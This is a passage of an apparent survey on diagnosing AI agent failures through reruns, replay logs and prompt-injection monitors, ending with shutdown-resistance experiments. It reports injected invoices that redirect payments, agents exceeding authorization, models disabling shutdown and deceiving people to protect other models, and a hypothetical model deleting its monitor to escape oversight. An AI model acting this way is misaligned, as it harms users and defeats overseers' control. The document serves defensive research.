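The two values add up to 0.91, the whole difference between the recorded run and a fully redrawn one. CAR's sampling estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and about 0 for a third step that played no part. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which counts much of the blame twice.

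All of these checks used synthetic models with planted answers, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how well CAR diagnoses real agents.

### Replacing a step with a better one

Other methods correct a step and test whether the run would then have succeeded. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write three corrected versions of each step in a failed run. A step scores 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several corrections succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

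CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 52.4% on school mathematics problems to 21.9% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult questions that require web searches.

In many of these reruns, a language model predicted the outcome. According to the paper's protocol, the software executed the corrected run only for the programming tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand from each of the two web-browsing sets and found precision of 90.9% and 86.2%.

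The model writing the corrections also had the right answer in its prompt, though it was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the result on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, and the main result there was only 21.9%. On those questions, a successful repair may be stronger evidence that knowing the answer helps than evidence of which step went wrong.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement to produce labelled examples. Starting at the first step of a failed run, DeepSeek-R1 writes a small correction, the agents continue from there, and a check determines whether they now succeed. If they don't, the process moves to the next step. The label is the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed. AgenTracer thus carries out the experiment that the Who&When annotators had only imagined.

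AgenTracer also takes successful runs, corrupts one step and lets the agents continue. If they then fail, it labels the corrupted step as the cause of the failure. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems.

The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find the decisive step from the log alone. When the model wasn't given the task's answer, training raised its accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One logs. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0% in the same test. Training on labels from reruns can therefore improve a small model considerably, though the best directly prompted models of 2026 have since scored higher on both kinds of log.

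### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Repairing one run doesn't show whether the agent would make the same mistake elsewhere. A missing report might mean that the agent tends to stop before saving its work, or that this task was unusually confusing. ProbeAgent, a system by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), separates these possibilities by building new tasks around a proposed explanation.

Each explanation has four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and the correction. ProbeAgent then writes "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If the agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved the report, in a sibling task it might have to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether the error recurs.

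ProbeAgent classifies an error as the agent's own behaviour if at least three siblings are tested and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them. If it recurs in none, ProbeAgent classifies it as specific to the original task. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage.

| Result of sibling tests | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
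| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

When a model with access to the full record wrote a plausible account of a failure, the behaviour it described was more than twice as likely not to recur at all as to meet the standard for a recurring behaviour.

This test can also miss a habit that appears only rarely. ProbeAgent gives the agent three attempts at each sibling, and one recurrence is enough for that sibling to count. If the agent makes the error in 10% of attempts, all nine attempts will be free of it 39% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup>), and ProbeAgent will wrongly classify the error as task-specific. If the agent makes the error in 30% of attempts, this happens only 4% of the time.

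Writing good siblings is also difficult. In 1,451 rounds of building test tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638. In 220 rounds, the reviewer found that the instructions left out a rule the agent needed. Without that review, some of ProbeAgent's tests would have been underspecified, and the resulting failures would have been wrongly attributed to the agent.

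### Why one rerun is not enough

Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs at a suspect step and compared correcting that step with rerunning from it unchanged. Correction rescued substantially more runs in four of the seven set-ups. On the mathematics problems in GSMPlus, however, the unchanged rerun rescued 42.1% of failures, and correction had no clear additional benefit.

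This casts doubt on results that lack such a comparison. The debugging system DoVer (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) edits an agent's plan or messages at a suspect point and continues from there. It recovered 49% of failures on GSMPlus. Luck could account for much of that figure, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

Agents recover by luck much less often on other tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures on web tasks and found that up to three complete restarts repaired at most 6.9% of them. Because the rate varies this much, no standard correction works for every experiment, and each one needs its own reruns with nothing changed.

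*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to score proposed corrections. The agent continues from the restored state five times with the correction and five times with its original action repeated as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. On 62 failures chosen because they rarely resolved on their own, the best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

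Five continuations are enough for an average over many failures, but they provide little evidence about a single one. Suppose three of five corrected runs succeed and none of the five placebo runs do. If the correction had no effect and three of the ten runs succeeded by chance, all three would be in the corrected group one time in twelve.

Scoring rules that stop at the first success are especially vulnerable to chance recoveries. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of recovering after any restart, regardless of what was changed. With three attempts per step, CausalFlow's rule would give a score of 1 to 27% of steps that didn't cause the failure. In a run with ten such steps, there is a 96% chance that at least one would score 1. With one attempt per step, AgenTracer's search for the earliest successful correction would have a 41% chance of stopping within the first five steps by luck, which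 would bias its labels towards early steps.

Repetition also improves a diagnosis based on weak evidence. In the earlier example of clarifying questions, with rates of 30% for underspecified requests and 10% for model errors, one observation allowed at most 60% accuracy. With ten independent reruns, the best monitor blames the request if the agent asks at least twice. The probability of that is 85.1% for an underspecified request and 26.4% for a model error. If the two causes are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

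$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.851-0.264)=79.3\%.$$

| Independent reruns | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 97% |

These figures assume that every underspecified request has the same 30% chance of prompting a question. Instead, 30% of such requests might always prompt one and the rest might never do so. Ten reruns of one request would then give the same result ten times, and if model errors were just as consistent across reruns, accuracy would stay at 60%.

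Rerunning an agent with one well-chosen change can reveal more about why it failed than repeating the same run many times. Suppose the investigator rewrites the request to remove the ambiguity, and the agent then succeeds in 90% of reruns if the request was at fault and in 30% if it was not. The investigator can then tell whether the request was at fault with 80% accuracy from one rerun and 88% from three, which is as accurate as twenty unchanged reruns in which the investigator only counts questions.

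All of this takes many more reruns when runs are long. The failed runs in ReplayRCA have 66 steps on average, so trying three corrections at every step would take almost 200 reruns, and continuing the run five times from each correction would take almost 1,000. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search in several stages, limits the number of reruns in one of its tests by trying the earliest stages first and stopping after four. That test therefore can't find a fault that enters at the fifth stage.

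### When a rerun misleads

Correcting a step can rescue a run even if that step did not cause the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several quite different edits could each repair the same failed run. Canale and Soulis likewise say that their score rewards an effective repair, even if it is not made at the earliest cause. In the payment example, an instruction to check the account holder's name before paying could prevent the loss in cases I, C and M, so its success would not show which case had occurred. To isolate a cause, the edit has to remove that cause and change nothing else.

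A correction can also give the agent extra help. A replacement message such as "the right payee is 2093" would make the run succeed whatever had gone wrong. ReplayRCA reduces this risk by allowing only one replacement action and deleting free-text explanations from it, so that the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan.

The opposite error occurs when later steps hide the effect of a change. If two faults are each enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so a method that replaces one step at a time may identify neither as a cause. Shapley values can handle this case. With the same 0.3 probabilities as before, but a bad outcome if either step goes wrong, each step's value is 0.245.

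A later step can also repair the damage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored a simulated agent environment at 24 points and compared the continuations with the original run. Up to 20 of the continuations diverged from the original, but comparing only the final grades would have missed this. The grade was the same every time because the program choosing the actions retried any call that failed.

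Editing the message history without restoring the environment creates another problem. If an agent deletes a file, and the investigator removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing, the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the event, or changing the history and the environment together.

### What a rerun needs from the record

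An ordinary log rarely contains enough to restart an agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behaviour in AI models, gives the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum, though later work suggests that more is needed.

| What to store | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions and all messages | To rebuild the model's input at the chosen step |
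| Every tool result, with the request that produced it | To supply the same result without calling the live service |
| Snapshots of files and databases during the run | To restore what the agent had already changed |
| Model version, settings and software configuration | To continue with the same agent |
| Order of events | To stop agents that work in parallel from acting in a different order |
| State of the random-number generators | To make tools that fail at random fail at the same points |

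Luan and colleagues' replay system, SymTrace, stores most of these. It restarts the agents and answers each request with the recorded result up to a chosen step, stopping if a request doesn't match the record. This reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete restarts. The remaining attempts didn't reproduce it because the model and tools run live after the chosen step.

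The guarantee holds only if the agents' software behaves identically when it receives identical results and the operator resets or isolates any outside service. Snapshots matter even when the messages are complete. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), which traces failed software security repairs, found the lowest agreement about where the failures began when the log kept only the final version of a file.

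A snapshot needs to include the position of any random-number generator, which is easy to forget. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, tools failed at random and the snapshots omitted this position. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at nine points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the position removed every difference. An operator testing a replay system should therefore compare a copy with the original run, not only with another copy.

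Pakhomov and Nijkamp used no language model in this experiment, and a hosted model would add its own randomness. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. A local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed can replay a run exactly.

Some of the conditions of an agent's original run can't be saved for a rerun. A search engine may return different pages a week later, and a bank won't reverse a transfer for a rerun. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services as limits on how precise any replay can be. CAR excludes real tools with side effects and uses mock ones instead. The misalignment essay suggests that a language model could simulate the missing results, but a simulated web page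 may lack the sentence that caused the failure. Reruns that edit a prompt to test a model's motives have the same problem.

Detailed recording can also affect the agent. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps with explicit dependencies. This lowered its accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repairs.

### What can run before an action executes

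CAR, CausalFlow and AgenTracer score a step by comparing final outcomes, so they need a finished run and come too late to stop a payment. But the harness can use part of the method earlier, by holding the proposed payment, having the model make the decision five more times without sending any money, and comparing the payee numbers.

In case M, the agent would choose a different payee in most reruns. In case U, its choices would be split between the two Alices. In cases I and C, it would choose 4417 every time, so agreement among the reruns doesn't prove that the payment is safe. Rerunning the decision without the invoice's text could expose case I, and asking the payment tool for the account holder's name could expose case C. Both checks happen before the money moves and add a short delay.

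In one test, ReplayRCA has a second model supervise a live run. The supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one of them. It decides by reading alone, and reruns are used afterwards to score its decision. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished failures but the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 percentage points lower on the same runs. An operator choosing a model to guard payments should therefore test it on unfinished runs.

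ProbeAgent can't stop a particular payment either, but before deploying an agent, an operator can run its sibling tasks to see which errors recur across them. Those are the errors worth adding a check for.

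## Can a monitor tell an injected instruction from a detail the user left to a tool?

Rerunning a payment without the invoice's text can expose an instruction planted in it, because the money then goes to the right person. But removing an honest invoice's text can also change the payment. If a user says "pay Alice" without giving an account number, the assistant has to get the number from a tool or a file, so that source should influence the payment.

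### An honest invoice with an old number

In a fifth version of the misdirected payment, case D (delegated detail), the user says, "Pay Alice's invoice, using the payee number printed on it." The assistant looks Alice up, opens the invoice and pays 4417, the number on the page. Alice wrote the invoice in good faith, but she has since changed accounts, and the payment service has given 4417 to somebody else. The log of tool names is the same as in the other four cases.

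In cases I and D, the number 4417 came from the invoice. If an investigator deletes that number and reruns the assistant, the assistant will probably use the number in the address book instead and pay Alice. The rerun therefore suggests an injected input in both cases. But case D has no attacker, and a rule against taking payee numbers from invoices would stop the assistant from doing what the user asked. A better repair is to check that the number still belongs to Alice.

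The two cases differ in the user's request. In case I, the user never allowed the invoice to determine who got the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes injection as a way around authorization, in which the agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions for someone who has none. The paper adds that filtering out malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom.

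### How monitors measure influence

Several monitors look for injected inputs by measuring what influenced an action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of outside text. When the agent proposes an action with side effects, such as a payment, a model calculates the probability of that action given the whole context, and again with one part removed. For an action *Y*, a context *C* and a part *X*, the support that *X* gives is

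$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X).$$

CausalArmor divides this by the length of the action's text. By default, it flags any piece of outside text that gives the action more support than the user's request does. A second model then removes suspected instructions from the flagged text, the software deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, and the agent chooses its action again. Commercial models often don't reveal the necessary probabilities, so a smaller open model calculates them.

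On average, 0.29% of attacks succeeded across the agents and attacks that Kim and colleagues tested. CausalArmor reduced the success rate from 88.9% to 3.7% against an attacker who could read the conversation and adapt to it.

In case D, however, the same calculation would probably raise a false alarm. Suppose the model gives the payment to 4417 a probability of 80% with the full context, 20% without the user's request, and 0.1% without the invoice, because it would then have to guess the number. In natural logarithms, the request's support is 1.4 and the invoice's is 6.7, so CausalArmor would flag the invoice even though the user told the assistant to rely on it.

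Influence scores can still explain an action well. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issued a refund when the customer had only asked about a late parcel. The paper's scores linked the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. Whether the agent had permission to give a refund is a separate question that depends on the shop's policy.

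*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) is meant to separate information from instructions. It has the agent make each decision a second time, with its earlier actions unchanged but the outside text rewritten to keep the facts and weaken the text's power to direct the agent. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending it.

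AttriGuard then checks whether the proposed tool call survives:

- If the second decision includes the same call, the call goes ahead.
- If it includes the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task.
- If it doesn't include the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

This should suit case D better, because the rewriting should preserve a fact like "the payee number is 4417" but stop a planted order to pay 4417 from working as an instruction.

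AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to 0% in He and colleagues' tests. They also tried 61 cases in which the attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise the attack up to 200 times. In these cases, the success rate was 6.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25% to 82% for the other defences. All the successful attacks tried to make the agent visit a particular website. The visit could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task, so the agent still made the call even when the text contained no order.

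The second decision roughly tripled the running time. It also caused false alarms, especially in long tasks, where every legitimate call has to pass its own test. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes a competing defence called SARA, measured how AttriGuard affected completion rates on tasks without attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work, AttriGuard lowered the rate by 13 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on information found along the way, the losses were 18 and 15 points. The larger losses on AgentDyn are consistent with AttriGuard sometimes mistaking necessary information for an instruction, though AgentDyn's tasks differ in other ways too.

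### The same action with a different source

Most tests of these monitors compare an attack with a normal run. The outside text, the action and the user's permission can all differ between the two, so the results don't show which difference the monitor detected. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases in which only the source of one necessary value changed.

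In one version of a payment, the user gives Alice's account number. In a second, the user asks to pay Alice, and a legitimate banking tool returns the same number. The user authorized both payments, and the money goes to the same account. In a third, the information also comes from the tool, but the payment goes to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned. The 24 cases cover sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace, with six of each.

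Ahad and colleagues scored these actions with CausalArmor's measure, using two models to calculate the probabilities. A negative change means the action looked more like an attack.

| Result | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when a tool supplied the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average change when the action became unauthorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
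| Cases that looked more like an attack when the action became unauthorized | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the change of source moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The measure responds to unauthorized actions, but on average it responds more strongly to a harmless change of source. At the default threshold, this change could turn an "allow" into a flag in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

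Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. Thresholds that flagged no authorized actions caught only 25.0% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. The best threshold for Gemma caught 39.6% of unauthorized actions and flagged none of the authorized actions paired with them. If the two kinds were equally common, a monitor using that threshold would be correct about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate is optimistic because Ahad and colleagues chose the threshold using the same cases they evaluated it on.

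A similar pattern appeared in 29 decisions from benchmark tasks without attacks. The user's request influenced the decision more than the outside text did in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7% of cases where a tool had to supply it.

The matched experiment is small, and the researchers wrote the unauthorized actions themselves instead of letting a model choose them. They also rebuilt CausalArmor from its published description because they had no code. In a separate check, their version let 3.4% of attacks succeed, compared with the 0.29% that Kim and colleagues reported, though the two figures cover different sets of models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the influence measure than about CausalArmor as a whole.

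When CausalArmor raises a flag, it also triggers rewriting, which may leave a legitimate account number intact. The reconstructed version flagged 18 of 26 harmless decisions, but Ahad and colleagues did not establish that the tasks then failed. A mistaken flag does more damage in a diagnosis, where it would start a search for an attacker who doesn't exist.

### From a suspicious call to a final outcome

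Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on the matched cases, with 240 trials each for authorized and unauthorized actions.

| What happened to the call | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the second decision included the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 (66.3% of those judged) | 86 (85.1% of those judged) |
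| Blocked overall | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model was stricter with unauthorized calls but received fewer of them, because the agent had often repeated the unauthorized call in its second decision. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall block rates runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorized actions to 14.6 points more, so the result doesn't prove that AttriGuard blocks authorized actions more often. But 113 of the 200 calls that AttriGuard blocked were authorized, which suggests that a block is weak evidence of an injected input.

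Another monitor, AgentWatcher, has a language model apply written rules to the text that influenced the action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including the 24 that the user had authorized. A monitor like this can detect an attempted injection without showing that the attempt caused the action.

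AttriGuard was a useful defence despite its mistakes on individual calls. In a live study of 14 tasks, Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block and recorded the final outcome. With conflicting text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The authorized outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, but that difference could be due to chance.

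The agent's behaviour after a block explains much of this. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals in the runs with conflicting text, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and none of those runs ended with the authorized outcome. When there was no conflicting text, the authorized outcome was less common with AttriGuard than without it, falling from 58.6% to 50.0% with ordinary text and from 85.7% to 74.3% with text that supported the user's request.

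The live study used only one fixed conflicting instruction, so it doesn't show how AttriGuard would perform against an attacker who adapts. It also revealed a bug in the tested version that let 18 of 168 calls with side effects run without the usual check after an earlier block. An investigator therefore can't assume that a call passed the check because no alarm was raised, unless the log shows that the check ran.

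### Recording what the user authorized

Authorization comes from the user's request, the operator's policy and any answers the user gives during the run. To use authorization as evidence, a monitor needs a record of what these sources permit and a measure of how strongly they influenced the agent.

*APEX* (2026) describes a defence that writes this record, called a contract, before the agent reads any outside text, so a planted instruction cannot change it. The contract lists the permitted actions and the permitted source of each argument. For "Pay Alice's invoice", the payee number could come only from the contact tool and the amount only from the invoice. In case D, the contract would let the payee number come from the invoice. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX works out the permitted values from the recorded tool results and checks the proposed values against them.

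A contract shows whether the payment was permitted but doesn't fully explain it. The monitor also has to trace where 4417 came from, including whether the invoice gave the number as a fact or as part of an instruction.

| Case | Permitted source of the payee number | Did that source give 4417? | Did the invoice contain an order to pay 4417? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Contact tool | Yes, for one of the two Alices | No |
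| I | Contact tool | No | Yes |
| C | Contact tool | Yes | No |
| M | Contact tool | No | No |
| D | Invoice | Yes | No |

The payment is unauthorized in both I and M, which differ only in the last column. Once the monitor has detected that the payment broke the contract, influence scores can help distinguish the two cases. Strong influence from the invoice points to an injected input, while weak influence suggests a model error.

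Cases C and D pass the authorization check just as a correct payment would. The monitor needs evidence from outside the contract, such as the account holder's name, to detect that anything went wrong.

A payment that exceeds the user's authorization is also weak evidence of an attack. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared 87 matched pairs of situations. Agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injection. The benchmark doesn't measure how common each cause is in real use, but it shows that agents often overstep without an attacker.

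*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes AuthGraph, another defence that combines authorization and provenance. It uses the user's request to decide which tools and sources are allowed, then checks the actual values. In one example, the user asks an agent to star a particular code repository, and an injected instruction makes it star another. The tool is allowed and the repository's name is supposed to come from the request, so the monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the name in the request with the name the agent used.

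*ARGUS* (2026) gives an example in which checking the type of action isn't enough. A malicious transfer stays within the boundary of the user's payment task, but it fails the provenance check because the only reason for it is a claim about a service charge that no valid evidence supports.

SARA distinguishes outside facts that fill in an existing permission from text that tries to widen it. If a user asks for a quarterly report to go to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier but cannot add another recipient. SARA keeps three records:

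- the permissions in the user's request
- actions and arguments that outside text proposed
- tool calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, with their results

An email address in a contact list is ordinary data. If the same address appears in an instruction to forward a report, SARA records it as a proposed recipient. The address keeps that label even if a later search returns it again, so repetition alone cannot authorize it.

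*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested the second and third records by removing them one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Records available | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.06% | 0.17% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| Without proposed actions | 3.37% | 3.02% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
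| Without successful calls | 0.00% | 0.12% | 53.5% | 42.1% |

The record of proposed actions mainly helps SARA stop attacks, while the record of successful calls mainly helps it avoid false alarms by showing that a value such as a file identifier came from a legitimate step in the task. An investigator needs both records to tell case I from a detail that a tool properly supplied.

Provenance is hard to track through a language model. Ordinary software can label a value and copy the label with it, but a model may summarise or rephrase the text and lose the connection to its source. APEX avoids this problem by recalculating the permitted value from the original tool results. CaMeL, an earlier defence, keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. In He and colleagues' tests, it also stopped every standard attack, but Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38.0% of ordinary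 tasks with it, compared with 57.6% without a defence.

APEX did better on both counts in its own tests. It reduced attack success to 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88.7% without a defence. But these tests don't measure whether the monitor can tell an injected input from a model error or an outdated invoice.

### When the request leaves nothing to check against

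A contract can record only what the request specified. In case U, a contract that allows "the number for Alice" permits paying either of the two Alices, so a payment to the wrong one passes.

The model that writes the contract could instead pick one Alice, but the contract would then record a guess as the user's decision. If the assistant later paid the other Alice, the monitor would report an unauthorized payment, even if the user meant that one. The log should therefore keep the user's exact words alongside the contract and mark the choice of Alice as unsettled, so that the monitor can abstain on whether the payment was authorized.

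*APEX* acknowledges that an ambiguous request can produce a contract that blocks legitimate work, and suggests clarifying the request first. An investigator could also later check the payment against the user's answer. In the benchmark from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents that ask more may also be more careful in other ways.

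Some requests let the content a tool returns decide entirely what the agent should do. If a user says "do the tasks in this email", anyone who can edit the email can add a task that the request appears to authorize. APEX cannot fully express such a request in a contract written in advance. He et al. excluded such cases from their evaluation, along with attacks that affect only the agent's text. Together, the excluded cases made up 62 of AgentDojo's 944 task-attack combinations.

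Case D has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose a fraudster changes the payee number on Alice's invoice to 4417 before the assistant opens it. The user's request, the text the assistant reads and the payment can be the same as in the honest version, and the invoice contains no instruction to detect, so the two runs are an ambiguous pair even in a complete trace. He et al. acknowledge that causal attribution cannot verify whether content is authentic when the user has delegated a decision to it. To tell fraud from an outdated number, an investigator would need evidence from outside the run, such as Alice's own copy of the invoice.

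## Can a monitor tell an unclear instruction from a misaligned model?

When an agent breaks a rule with no attacker involved, it may have misunderstood its instructions or it may be misaligned. Researchers have studied these two causes most closely in shutdown experiments, where some models kept working after they received a message that the machine was about to turn off.

### Models that kept working

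Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when the prompt had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown.

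A drive to survive would explain this, but so would conflicting instructions, because a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems. To test the second explanation, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
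| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| The prompt says that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the prompt adds that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem, so a model that first tried to save its answers failed. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so the two teams' rates aren't comparable.

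OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs of each. BlueDot's replication, with 100 runs of o4-mini, again found no resistance once the prompt stated the priority. Even after 1,000 runs without resistance, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The DeepMind team also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one, it also considered that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The team blamed ambiguous instructions and described the danger as more about accidents than misalignment, although it did not rule out that Gemini had a mild preference for staying on.

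### What the clarified instruction leaves open

Critics replied that the original warning was already fairly clear. One compared it to a teacher telling pupils during a maths quiz to let go of their pen if somebody tries to take it. A pupil who hid the pen could hardly say the instruction was unclear. The DeepMind team thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, a player may reasonably assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

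Some of Palisade's results fit the escape-room explanation badly. Harder maths problems made almost no difference to resistance, but they should have reduced it if models took the shutdown for the real test because the maths was so easy. Resistance also increased when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the developer's, which normally has more authority. A model that was merely unsure which instruction ranked higher should have become more compliant. Some models still resisted under Palisade's clarified prompts, though the DeepMind team found its own wording more effective.

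A drive to finish tasks would also explain the data. Palisade Research says current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, and its researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive. The two teams agree on that point. The table below lists the results each explanation predicts.

| Version | Confusion about priority | Drive to finish the task | Strong drive to survive |
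|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Some resistance | Some resistance | Resistance |
| Shutdown takes priority | None | None, if the drive yields to clear instructions | Resistance |
| Priority, plus replacement by a newer model | None | None, if the drive yields to clear instructions | At least as much resistance |
| Shutdown after the task | None | None | Resistance |

The results are strong evidence against the explanation in the last column. But the first two explanations predict the same result in every row, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

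*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) describes a test, taken from earlier work by Ward and colleagues, that helps to show what a model was aiming at. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when an ambulance is already on the way, it intended to get the ambulance called. The last version of the shutdown experiment is close to this test. The model stopped resisting once it had submitted its answers, which suggests that it was aiming to finish. It may still have believed that the user wanted it to finish at any cost.

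The clarified instruction may also have overridden a motive that was there all along. Bayes' rule shows how much a successful clarification should change an investigator's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{motive}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{confusion}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{motive})}{P(\text{confusion})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{motive})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{confusion})}.$$

Suppose confusion and a misaligned drive are equally likely explanations for a model's behaviour, and a clear instruction would stop the behaviour 95% of the time if the model was confused. If the instruction would also work 90% of the time against a weak drive to finish tasks, then seeing the behaviour stop lowers the probability of that drive only from 50% to 49%. If it would work only 10% of the time against a strong drive to survive, seeing the behaviour stop lowers the probability of that drive from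 50% to 10%. Clarifying an instruction is therefore a good test only for motives that would usually persist after the clarification.

Opinions differ on how much it matters if a model takes its goals from the prompt. Nanda argued that the operator can then put limits in the prompt too, which is much safer than a model having a lasting goal of its own. Others answered that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model can come up with a plan to avoid shutdown in every new session. An operator can forbid one such plan in advance but can't list them all.

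Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which models deceived people and disabled shutdown to protect other models. A drive to finish the assigned task explains this behavior less easily, because the models were defying their instructions. But an investigator would still need to test the same kind of variations, including a clear statement of priority, before deciding whether the models wanted to protect other models or misread the scenario.

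### From a suspicious action to a motive

In 2026, researchers began using the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a worrying action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

How a company should respond to a failure depends on whether the model was confused or misaligned. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and deleted the code only to make the system faster, the company could block destructive actions until a user approves them. If it deleted the code to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the block, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

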